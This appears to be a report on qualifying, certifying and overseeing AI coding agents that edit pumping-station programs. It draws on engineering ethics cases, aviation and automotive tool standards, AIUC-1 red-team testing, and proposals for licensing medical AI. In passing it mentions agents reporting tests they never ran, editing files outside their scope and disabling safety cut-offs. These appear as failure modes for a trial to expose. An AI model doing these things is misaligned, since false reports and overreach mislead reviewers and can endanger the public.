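NSPE's ethics board examined this question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client hired an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI to draft the report and the plans, although the design tool was new to the market and Engineer A had never used it before.

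Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had reviewed the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary citations. The board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI itself in preparing them.

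The finding on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, which excludes engineers who only review documents after they are prepared. Engineer A had some involvement beforehand, having observed the site for over a year, supplied the material and refined the prompts, but the board relied mainly on the review afterwards. For designs, the board described a more active role, similar to directing an intern, in which the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and makes sure they make sense before accepting them. Before the agent starts work at the pumping stations, an engineer would do well to specify which alarms and cut-offs must stay unchanged, as well as inspecting the program at the end.

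NSPE's ethics board concluded that engineers have no duty to tell clients they used AI unless the contract requires it, though it encouraged disclosure when AI plays a significant role. PEGNL, the Newfoundland regulator, requires disclosure whenever AI materially influences what the engineer delivers. PEGNL's rule seems better for agents, because disclosure takes little effort and gives the client a reason to ask how the engineer checked the work.

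In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Monica Gilmore, executive director of the Mississippi licensing board, noted that engineers are accountable for whatever they seal, but questioned whether that is enough to protect the public when they use AI in a design. The ethics case suggests that it isn't. Engineer A was fully accountable and still sealed plans without the required safety features, an omission the client happened to notice. Accountability gives engineers a reason to check carefully, but it doesn't make the tool more reliable or give a busy reviewer more time.

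NSPE also wants responsibility to extend beyond the engineer who seals the work. Its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) covered people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. The current version also covers people who deploy them, and NSPE wants to hold all of these people to the standards of professional engineering licensure. The contractor's staff who choose the agent's tools and permissions could be among them. There is a good case for including these staff, since a reviewer may be unable to see a mistake in the configuration. But NSPE, as a membership society, cannot impose the requirement, and the licensing examination for software engineers no longer exists.

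### Approving a design without approving its designer

A certification body can judge a design without deciding whether its designer is competent. Yu, Tao and colleagues tried this with a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026). Their system uses a language model to run conventional engineering programs that shape the structure, choose the dimensions of its parts and simulate wind and waves. When a result breaks a design limit, the system changes the design and runs the programs again.

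An automated reviewer then scores each candidate out of 100 for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. Yu and colleagues submitted the highest-scoring design, with 91 points, to the China Classification Society for Approval in Principle, an endorsement of a design at the concept stage. The society sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them.

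According to Yu and colleagues, the society granted the approval after three rounds of questions. Its experts asked first about the overall design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team responded with further analyses and design revisions, so the approved design also benefited from the society's review. Approval in Principle does not replace final classification, and people still do the detailed design and construction.

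Yu and colleagues calculate that the foundation needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a comparable one that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The approval is good evidence that this concept met the society's rules, but much weaker evidence that the system's next design would meet them.

Yu and colleagues go further, arguing that the approval validates their automated reviewer, which accepts designs scoring at least 85, as a predictor of professional judgement. One approved design with a score of 91 cannot establish this, because the society might also have approved designs that scored below 85. To test whether the threshold separates good designs from bad ones, they would have to submit some of those designs too.

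The system's logs let the team trace each of the society's questions to the calculation behind the disputed figure. This would help an engineer demonstrate responsible charge, although a log of where a number came from doesn't necessarily show that the assumption behind it was right. Yu and colleagues propose that the engineer who submits an AI-generated design should remain accountable for it.

Three rounds of expert questions are practical for one large foundation, but not for hundreds of small changes to pump programs. The contractor can therefore use outside approval for a few major designs, but it also needs evidence about the agent for routine work.

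### Agents as engineers in training

Wilke suggests treating each agent as an "engineer in training" who gains experience from a supervisor's criticism. NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, similarly likens AI's contribution to a design error to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer. The comparison works well for responsibility, since the supervising engineer answers for the work whether an agent or a junior engineer did it. It also encourages supervisors to ask questions instead of trusting a polished report.

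Wilke's bracket shows how comparing an agent to a trainee can mislead. The agents estimated its arms at 125 millimetres long and its steel at 2.5 millimetres thick, but Wilke then measured 150 and 3. Five of the ten dimensions Wilke compared fell outside the agents' own margin of ±15%. A trainee with only a photograph would probably have asked for measurements, but Wilke had designed the system to infer everything from the image.

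The agents calculated a bending stress of 480 megapascals, far above the allowable 133, and concluded that the bracket was too weak for the shelf load they had assumed. With the measured length and thickness, the same formula gives 400, so the conclusion holds. But the agents had used too short an arm length, which lowered the calculated stress, and too small a steel thickness, which raised it, so the errors partly cancelled out. A supervisor who checked only the conclusion would have learned little about the quality of the work.

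Agents also learn differently from trainees. In Wilke's scheme, the engineer's corrections become rules in the agent's memory, and recurring ones become part of its instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. Wilke carried out only the first round and did not test whether the corrections improved later analyses. They could even introduce errors, since a rule to prefer 150 millimetres for similar-looking brackets would be wrong for one that is 125 millimetres long. Each new rule also changes the agent's configuration, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

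The biggest difference between a trainee and an agent is that only the trainee can eventually obtain a licence and take over responsibility from the supervisor. Wilke insists that a registered engineer must personally certify the analysis, however accurate the system becomes. A good record might justify authorising the agent to do a wider range of work, but the supervisor would still be responsible.

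Treating agents as trainees could also leave fewer opportunities for human trainees. If agents do the calculations that junior engineers now learn from, fewer people may gain the competence that North Carolina expects of a supervisor. NCSEA recommends continuing mentoring and manual calculation for this reason.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Licensing boards can discipline engineers, but courts decide who must compensate the people harmed. In the United States and other common-law countries, someone suing an engineer for negligence generally has to prove that the engineer failed to take reasonable care. The engineer's firm is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and the firm normally has the contract with the client.

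Using AI does not appear to change who is responsible. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) Research Institute interviewed 21 people, including engineers, clients, technology vendors, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. They consistently said that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. The legal and insurance specialists added that liability arises when engineers fail to review AI output properly, not simply because the output is wrong. These are informed opinions, and courts may disagree.

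A standard of reasonable care could leave some victims without compensation. If an agent makes an error that a careful engineer would probably miss, the engineer may not have been negligent, and the vendor may have excluded its liability by contract. The utility or its customers could then bear the loss, unless the contractor had promised a particular result or a court found it negligent to use the agent for that task at all.

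Software vendors commonly disclaim any warranty that their product suits a particular purpose, and cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over a set period. Suppose a faulty pump program causes $3 million of damage and the contractor is liable for all of it. If the vendor pays its cap of $60,000 and the contractor's insurance pays its limit of $2 million, the contractor must pay the remaining $940,000.

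Such a disclaimer binds the contractor, which agreed to it, but generally not a neighbour whose house floods. The neighbour might sue the vendor for negligence or for supplying a defective product, though legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product. It could also be hard to prove that the vendor caused the damage, because one company may have supplied the model and another the software that runs it, while the contractor wrote the instructions and approved the change.

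The contractor can reduce this uncertainty before it signs. It could ask the vendor for a higher cap, advance notice of model changes and access to logs after an incident. PEGNL recommends that contracts settle liability for work influenced by AI. The ACEC Research Institute reports that some infrastructure owners have begun adding their own clauses on permitted uses, confidentiality and disclosure. A contractor that ignored such a clause could breach its contract even if its design was sound.

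Professional liability insurance covers claims that a firm was negligent in its professional services. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover an engineer's careless review of an agent's work, much as it would cover a careless review of a junior engineer's drawings. But an AI exclusion or a narrow definition of professional services could remove that cover. Policies also commonly exclude liability that a firm takes on only by contract, so a contractor that guarantees error-free output from its agent may not be insured for that guarantee.

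It is unclear how widely insurers exclude or restrict AI-assisted engineering. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to reassess their insurance as they use more AI, but its chapter on professional liability gives no policy terms. The contractor should therefore describe the agent's authorised scope to its insurer and get a written answer on whether the policy covers work within that scope. Insurers might also make cover depend on a certificate for the agent.

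NCSEA expects lawsuits over unsafe designs produced with AI. Some of the people ACEC Research Institute interviewed said that such lawsuits were already starting to emerge, and that attention was shifting from whether a firm used AI to how it reviewed the results. The institute suggests that firms may later have to explain why they did not use AI to help check a design. If agents become reliable at finding errors that people miss, a court could eventually decide that reasonable care includes using one.

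## Should an agent be approved as a tool, certified as a product or licensed as a worker?

Insurers, courts and clients may want to see that a contractor chose its agent with care. Engineering already has several kinds of approval that could apply. Aircraft and car makers approve software tools for a particular use, certification bodies check products against a published standard, and public boards license people to practise. One agent could go through all of these, because they cover different things. A certificate might show that an agent rarely leaks passwords without showing that it can program a pump.

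For the pumping stations, the contractor should start by treating the agent as a tool. That approach bases the amount of testing on the harm an error could do and the chance that someone would catch it. A product certificate can help the contractor choose between vendors. A licence would add little while an engineer has to approve the work.

### How aviation approves software tools

A faulty tool can damage everything it works on. A compiler, for instance, turns a programmer's text into instructions for a processor, so a bug in it can make a correct program unsafe.

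Aviation's standard for such tools is *DO-330* (2011), from the US standards organisation RTCA. It supplements DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. A company must qualify a tool only if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires. The rigour of the qualification depends on what the tool could get wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft software could be.

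The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes code for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft needs TQL-1, because the tool could insert an error into that software. TQL-1 demands about as much rigour as the aircraft software itself. The same tool needs only TQL-4 if a failure of the software would have minor effects.

A tool that only checks code can miss errors but can't introduce them, so it usually needs only tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5). At this level, the company defines what the tool must do and shows that it works as defined in the environment where it will be used, without needing the developer's internal records. If the company also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other checks, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

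Under these rules, a company qualifies a tool so that it can skip a check. Agents built on language models would be hard to qualify at the strict levels. At TQL-1, the strictest, the tool's developer is expected to trace its code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. An aircraft maker can still use an unqualified agent if people or qualified tools verify everything it produces.

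That may also take less time. In an invented example, an engineer spends two hours reviewing each of 500 changes a year, or 1,000 hours in total. If qualifying an agent well enough to drop the review took 400 hours each time, and the vendor replaced the model three times a year, qualification would take 1,200 hours a year, so the contractor would do better to keep reviewing.

### Applying the car makers' table to the pumping stations

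*ISO 26262* (2018), the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a table to set the required rigour. A company first asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. It then rates its confidence that its other work would prevent or catch the malfunction. The lowest rating applies when no later step includes a systematic check, so people would find the error only by chance.

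| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | High confidence of catching it | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL stands for tool confidence level. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 require evidence that the tool itself is dependable.

The standard does not apply to water utilities. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, is closer to their work, and it classes tools mainly by whether their output can end up in the running program. But the car makers' table also takes account of later checks, which makes it more useful for deciding how to use an agent. The contractor might fill it in like this:

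| Task and checks | Could an error get in or go unnoticed? | Confidence of catching it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a program for a new employee's general reading | No | Makes no difference | TCL1 |
| Trace which alarms depend on which sensor; an engineer spot-checks the result | Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Write and run tests; an engineer reviews the list of tests | Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Draft a single-pump change; an engineer reviews it and runs tests that someone else wrote | Yes | High, if trials confirm it | TCL1 |
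| Draft the same change and write its tests; nobody examines either closely | Yes | Low | TCL3 |

These ratings are judgements, and another engineer might reasonably choose different ones. The last two rows matter most because the agent and the task are the same, but the rating rises from the least demanding level to the most demanding when the checks change. If the contractor cuts back on review when it gets busy, it therefore needs more evidence about the agent.

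The contractor also has to justify the "high" rating, because a correlated failure can let a faulty program pass its checks, as happened in the PLCWorld tests. The contractor could put known faults into some draft changes and count how many the reviewer and the tests catch. Without such a trial, "medium" would be a safer assumption.

For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 lists four kinds of evidence, and recommends some more strongly than others depending on the level and the danger:

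- **Experience from earlier use.** This counts only if the earlier use was comparable and the company kept systematic records of malfunctions. A new model version would undermine such a record.
- **An assessment of how the developer built the tool.** The contractor could ask a vendor about its testing and release process, but it is unlikely to see how another company trained the underlying model.
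- **Development of the tool to a safety standard.** General-purpose language models were not built this way.
- **Validation.** The company tests the tool against its requirements, analyses any malfunctions and examines how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions.

Validation is the most practical of these methods for an agent, and it is close to what qualification means in this report. ISO 26262 also expects a company to record the tool's version, configuration, operating environment and purpose. A car maker that qualifies a compiler already knows that the result may not hold for the next version.

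But an agent is harder to validate than a compiler. A programming language has a definition, so a tester can say what the compiler should do with any valid program. An agent accepts almost any instruction, so the contractor can test it properly only after narrowing its job, for example to changing the start and stop levels of one pump.

A more serious gap is that the table considers only errors in a tool's output. An agent whose drafts get thorough review could therefore be rated TCL1 and still need testing for harmful actions it takes while producing them.

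### A precedent from nuclear inspection

The nuclear industry has adapted an established qualification method to machine learning. Inspectors send ultrasound through reactor welds and look for echoes from cracks, and software can now help interpret the signals. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) covers such systems in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021).

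ENIQ's general method treats the equipment, the procedure and the people as one inspection system. Inspectors examine test pieces with known flaws, and in blind trials they don't know where the flaws are. The organisation also writes a technical justification, in which it argues from physics, computer models and earlier results that the inspection will find flaws the test pieces didn't include. A qualification body independent of the inspectors assesses the evidence.

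The written argument is harder to make for machine learning because physics explains how an echo forms but not how a trained model classifies it, so more of the argument must rest on data. The organisation has to keep test examples separate from training examples, or the model could score well simply because it was trained on the answers.

The contractor could use the same combination. It might test its agent on copies of ten stations and then argue in writing that the results extend to 30 others, because all of them use the same make of controller and have no more than three pumps. If one of the 30 turned out to have a different controller, the argument would not cover it, and the contractor would have to test the agent there separately. If the contractor relied on a trial alone, this reasoning would be unstated, and nobody could easily see when it stopped being true.

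The precedent is encouraging but limited. An inspection model has a narrow job, and an examiner can compare its answer with a crack of known size. An agent's pump program is harder to mark because many different versions can be acceptable.

### Certifying the product

Several agent vendors now hold a certificate under AIUC-1, a commercial standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. Lovable (2026), whose agent builds applications from written requests, counts 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A vendor must support its case with written policies, technical safeguards and working procedures, and outside testers attack the agent every quarter.

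Some AIUC-1 requirements would be useful at the pumping stations. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. It also lists external tests, at least every three months, of whether an agent produces harmful outputs or goes beyond its intended scope. Scope matters to the contractor because it wants an agent that will decline to edit an emergency cut-off even if a hurried engineer asks.

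AIUC-1 certification begins by defining what the certificate will cover. The vendor then gathers evidence, the agent undergoes technical tests, and an auditor writes a report. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, this takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months if testing continues at least every three months.

The standard also has requirements specific to agents that write code. According to Moras in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, these cover protecting passwords and other secrets, secure code, the agent's identity and permissions, and secure connections to outside tools. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so certificates issued a year apart may reflect different requirements.

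Lovable announced its certificate on July 22, 2026, and described itself as the first certified platform for coding agents. Cursor, a widely used programming tool, also has a certificate. Testers examined Cursor's agents in the code editor and in the cloud, in a setup meant to represent a typical large customer. Over two rounds and several thousand scenarios, they tried to get the agents to write vulnerable code, run unsafe commands and delete data. Moras, writing for Cursor, reports that the safeguards held and the product passed.

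The number of scenarios is weak evidence by itself. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, reports more than 900 technical tests for its own certified agent, but the difference in number does not make Cursor's examination several times as good. Testers might learn less from a thousand variations of one request than from fifty different requests. A buyer would learn more from knowing which kinds of failure the testers looked for and how often each occurred. Cursor's announcement gives no failure rates, though it directs customers to a report with detailed results.

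AIUC-1 covers some of what the car makers' table misses, such as an agent running a destructive command while working on an otherwise acceptable change. A certificate could therefore save the contractor from repeating basic tests for data leaks and unsafe commands. The certificate would not show whether the agent can write a program that handles a stuck water-level reading.

The certificate is also evidence only about the configuration that was tested. The testers examined Cursor with its safeguards on, including Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run. If the contractor turned Auto-review off to save time, or connected the agent to its own controller software, it would be using a configuration the testers had not examined.

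### Who checks the certifier?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser pointed out that the standard did not define "AI agent", so a vendor could decide what counted as one and which agent to submit. The vendor could also choose which tools, data and setting the certificate covered. A vendor with a cautious assistant and a more powerful agent could certify the assistant and advertise the certificate on its home page.

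Vendors also choose their own auditors. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, now audits vendors' policies and controls too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Auditors who compete for repeat business may hesitate to ask awkward questions. Zeltser warns of what happened to SOC 2, a common type of report on how service companies protect data, where promises of "fast and easy" audits have hurt credibility. The risk is smaller for the technical tests, because AIUC conducts those itself.

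The most serious objection to that arrangement is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be too generous. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, also cautions that a single small company drives the initiative.

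AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* similarly argues that an insurer willing to risk its own money provides firmer accountability than a voluntary code.

The reply is partly convincing, but how convincing depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. The cover comes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which several insurers can share a risk. Suppose a weak agent has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a $2 million claim. If AIUC bore the whole loss, certifying that agent would cost it an average of $20,000 a year. If it bore a tenth, the average cost would be $2,000, which the income from certification could easily exceed.

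Insurers can also misjudge risk even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, bond insurers such as Ambac guaranteed mortgage securities that later failed, having underestimated how many borrowers would default at once. An insurer of AI agents faces a similar problem if one faulty model update affects many customers in the same week.

Insurance also covers only the losses named in the policy. An insurer has little financial reason to test for a flood it would not have to pay for. The contractor should therefore ask whether the policy covers damage to a customer's neighbours as well as the customer's own costs.

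*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs, which governs SOC 2, has since partnered with AIUC on a certification that reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents. Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The institute's long experience of setting rules for auditors could help address the concern about lax audits, but it would do less about the conflict of interest unless someone other than the insurer ran the tests.

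A buyer can protect itself by reading the report behind the certificate. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results. Buyers should also look closely at the evidence on safety and society, because a vendor may be able to meet some of those requirements with documents alone. If the report names an older model than the one on sale, the buyer should treat the report as background information.

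### Auditing the company behind the agent

Some certificates and audits examine a company instead of its agent. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and accredited bodies certify organisations against it. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, since a company with sound procedures can still have a poor agent, and one with a good agent may have no procedure for dealing with complaints.

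Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit examines the developer and does not establish that an agent built on its model can do a particular task. A developer could pass even if a contractor's agent used its model with the wrong station description and wrote faulty pump programs.

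Such audits may still help the contractor indirectly by checking the developer's procedures for testing new models and reporting incidents, which the contractor cannot inspect itself. A developer with reliable procedures is a better supplier.

### Proposals to license medical AI

Medicine has produced the most developed proposals for licensing AI as a worker. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra suggest licensing generative AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, which suits a narrow product from one manufacturer. But a generative system, they say, might combine one company's model, another's additional training and plug-ins from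 several more, with nobody clearly accountable for the whole.

Under the proposal, an AI system would first take the equivalent of national board examinations in defined skills. It would then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as doctors do during residency. The licence would state which functions the system could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

A committee at each hospital would still decide which of the licensed functions the system could perform there, monitor the results and switch it off if they fell below a threshold. Every year, the system would take updated tests and a board would review its clinical performance. The board could put it on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and would record these actions in a public database.

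Under the scheme Bressman and colleagues propose, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted licences and higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. Ideally, a new federal board would run the whole scheme, but Bressman and colleagues also describe a version in which the FDA assesses systems beforehand and state medical boards handle discipline.

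The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills for state legislatures, proposes a more permissive design in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It would license the company that operates the AI service and require that company to name a physician as medical director and an official who answers to the regulator. A regulator can fine a company or question its officials, neither of which would make sense with a model.

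The draft *Clinical AI Services Act*, which the state legislators' network ALEC posted for debate, defines three classes of licence. Class A covers clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers those that do, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no independent diagnosis. Each licence also has an autonomy level. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for the pumping stations.

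| Level | Medical use | Comparable use at the pumping stations |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A use that needs no licence, but whose operator chooses to get one | Explaining a program to an engineer |
| L1 | Advice on critical or time-sensitive conditions | Advising an operator during a flood alarm |
| L2 | Carrying out a diagnosis or treatment while a clinician can intervene | Loading a program while an engineer watches and can stop it |
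| L3 | Diagnosing or treating without human supervision of each case | Changing live programs with no engineer reviewing each change |

New licensees would spend up to two years in a supervised trial scheme before getting a full licence. The state would have to decide within 90 days of a complete application. During the trial, the bill would limit the damages patients could recover for harm such as pain and suffering.

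The bill makes it hard to tighten the rules later. A general rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need the votes of six of the nine members of an advisory board. Four members could therefore block it, and the draft reserves four seats for experts in fields such as technology, ethics and administration. The Cicero Institute defends this as protection against doctors who might restrict AI to protect their incomes. That risk is real, but the voting requirement could also delay the response to a newly discovered danger. The regulator could still suspend an individual company.

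The two proposals differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. Bressman and colleagues would have a system demonstrate each skill before using it on patients outside a supervised pilot. The Cicero Institute would allow AI services unless someone identifies a specific risk, because it regards long waits and doctor shortages as harms that delay would prolong. That argument is weaker for pumping stations, because a utility can usually keep supplying water while its contractor takes another month to update a program.

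### What would carry over to engineering?

The division between a central examination and local approval would carry over well to agents. A shared examination could test whether agents can write control programs for a set of standard stations, so contractors would not each have to build the same tests. Each contractor would then check the agent on its own equipment and decide which tasks to allow. Local approval would still be necessary because, as the PLCWorld results showed, an agent can succeed on simple tasks and still fail on linked ones.

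A public record of suspensions would also help. If an agent disabled a pump's cut-off in one city, contractors elsewhere would want to know before using a similar configuration. The Cicero Institute also proposes counting serious near misses as "reportable events". Engineering could adopt the same rule, since a fault that a reviewer catches can be as informative about an agent as one that causes a flood.

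Shifting liability to developers also deserves attention. A vendor that caps its liability at the fees its customer paid loses little when its agent fails. If vendors had to bear more of the loss on tasks they advertise as needing no supervision, they would have a stronger reason to advertise carefully.

An examination would be harder to build for engineering than for medicine. Hospitals perform the same functions many thousands of times, and patient records often show what happened next. Two bridges or treatment plants may have little in common, and a design error can remain hidden for decades. An engineering board would therefore find it easier to license an agent for narrow, repetitive work, such as routine pump changes, than for design in general.

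Most of the work planned for the pumping-station agent would also fall outside a licensing scheme like the one in the bill. The bill excludes software that only advises a licensed clinician who keeps independent authority over the decision. By analogy, an agent that drafts a change for an engineer to review would need no licence. ALEC's draft does require a licence for advice on critical conditions if people rely on that advice instead of their own judgement. The agent would therefore need a licence if an engineer approved its changes to a flood alarm without reading them.

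So a licence for engineering agents would matter mainly if lawmakers wanted to let them act without an engineer's approval. The contractor does not need that yet. If it ever does, licensing the company that operates the agent would be easier than licensing the agent, since many US states already require authorisation for engineering firms as well as individual engineers.

### When does an agent count as a software engineer?

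Calling an agent an engineer suggests that it can do more than write code. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, set four conditions for using the term:

- The agent can handle work beyond coding, such as requirements, design, testing and operations, even when the problem changes and information is incomplete.
- It plans and uses tools.
- It works with people, which includes coordinating, responding to feedback and negotiating.
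- It respects human values and ethical responsibilities, justifies its decisions and supports oversight.

These conditions describe a good colleague better than a coding test does. An agent that writes excellent code but never questions a contradictory requirement would fail the first condition, and possibly the third. But the paper offers them as a vision, without pass marks or trials, so two assessors could disagree about whether an agent "negotiates" well enough, with no test result to settle it.

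The contractor also doesn't need an agent that meets all four conditions. An agent that only writes tests for pump programs would fail the first but could still be safe and useful within its authorised scope. An agent that met all four might never have seen the contractor's make of controller. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to examine when a vendor advertises an "AI engineer". For example, the contractor could give the agent a request with two conflicting pump levels and see whether it asks which is right.

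Aleti and colleagues also separate trust, which is a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is the set of properties that justify that decision. A job title can increase trust without changing trustworthiness. Some places protect the title "engineer" for this reason. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a fellow engineer may check its work less carefully than one who thinks of it as a tool.

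### Knowing which agent did the work

Approval of any kind is useless if nobody can tell which agent it applies to. Suppose the contractor's agent logs in with an engineer's account. After a faulty change, the records would show the engineer's name, and the contractor could not suspend the agent without locking out the engineer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has begun work on this problem. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre on how organisations could verify an agent's identity and set and enforce its permissions. The centre may build a demonstration that applies existing identity standards to agents. NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative early in 2026, which is expected to cover security, testing and ways for agents from different vendors to work together.

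NIST's guidance is voluntary, but customers and regulators often adopt it. A utility could require contractors to follow it, much as some already require SOC 2 reports from software suppliers.

The contractor can and should now give each agent its own account, tied to a recorded configuration and limited to the folders and tools that the authorised scope allows. When the vendor changes the model, the contractor can disable the account until it decides whether the earlier approval still holds. These identity controls let the contractor enforce its limits and trace each change to the agent that made it, but they cannot show that an agent is competent.

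## What should an agent have to show before it is given a task?

Before the contractor lets its agent edit pump programs, even on copies, it needs evidence that the agent can do this well. The most useful evidence comes from giving the agent realistic samples of the job and having people who know what a good result looks like mark its work. If the agent passes, it can work alongside the engineers for some weeks without affecting anything, and then draft real changes under close review.

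Testing an agent on a few hundred varied tasks can show that it seldom makes ordinary mistakes. Showing that it almost never disables an emergency cut-off would take thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, so the contractor also needs other safeguards against such rare errors.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Vendors often advertise coding agents with scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from the history of open-source software projects. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. One set of tests checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that the rest of the program still works.

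METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run such projects would accept the repairs that pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as 100% when scoring the AI changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

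Some objections were about style. In other cases the change did not solve the problem, or it broke other code. The models had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get, and the newest model dates from 2025, so the gap may well be smaller today. But automatic tests still don't examine the whole change as a maintainer does.

Benchmarks also lose value as they age. Companies train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the tasks and their solutions. Flawed tasks also matter more once models can do most of the sound ones, because the flaws then account for much of the remaining difference between models' scores. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark was no longer a meaningful measure of coding ability and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

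OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. Pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and OpenAI then audited the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and five software engineers examined each of them. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks.

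The flaws distort scores in both directions. Some tests rejected correct programs for lacking details that the task never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete programs passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

The contractor can still use public scores to draw up a shortlist, but it needs to base its decision on tasks from its own work that no model has seen.

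### Setting the scope and listing the harmful errors

The trial's tasks should come from the scope the contractor wants to authorise, which here is single-pump changes drafted on copies of the programs. An engineer who knows the stations then lists the errors that could hurt someone or damage property, and works out how the trial could expose each one.

| Harmful error | Possible result | How to expose it in a trial |
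|---|---|---|
| Weakening an emergency cut-off | Overflow or a damaged pump | Raise the simulated water level until the pumps should stop |
| Trusting a frozen level reading | Overflow or an empty reservoir | Hold the reading still while the simulated level changes |
| Confusing metres with feet | Pumps start at the wrong level | Give a request in feet for a program that uses metres |
| Editing a file outside the scope | A change that nobody reviews | Compare every file before and after the run |
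| Reporting a test that it never ran | A reviewer relies on false evidence | Compare the agent's report with the log of its commands |

The contractor should count these errors separately from minor ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Two agents might each fail five tasks in 100, one by leaving out explanatory comments and the other by removing cut-offs. They would have the same success rate, but only the first would be fit for the job.

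The contractor should also write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because a team that has spent two months preparing an agent will be tempted to decide afterwards that a failure was unfair. The pass mark might allow minor errors in up to 5% of tasks but no harmful ones.

### Freezing the configuration

The contractor then records the configuration and stops changing it. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, who ran the turbine trial at GKN Aerospace, advise companies to fix the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and to log them with every run. If a vendor won't let customers stay on one model version, the contractor may end up using a model it never tested.

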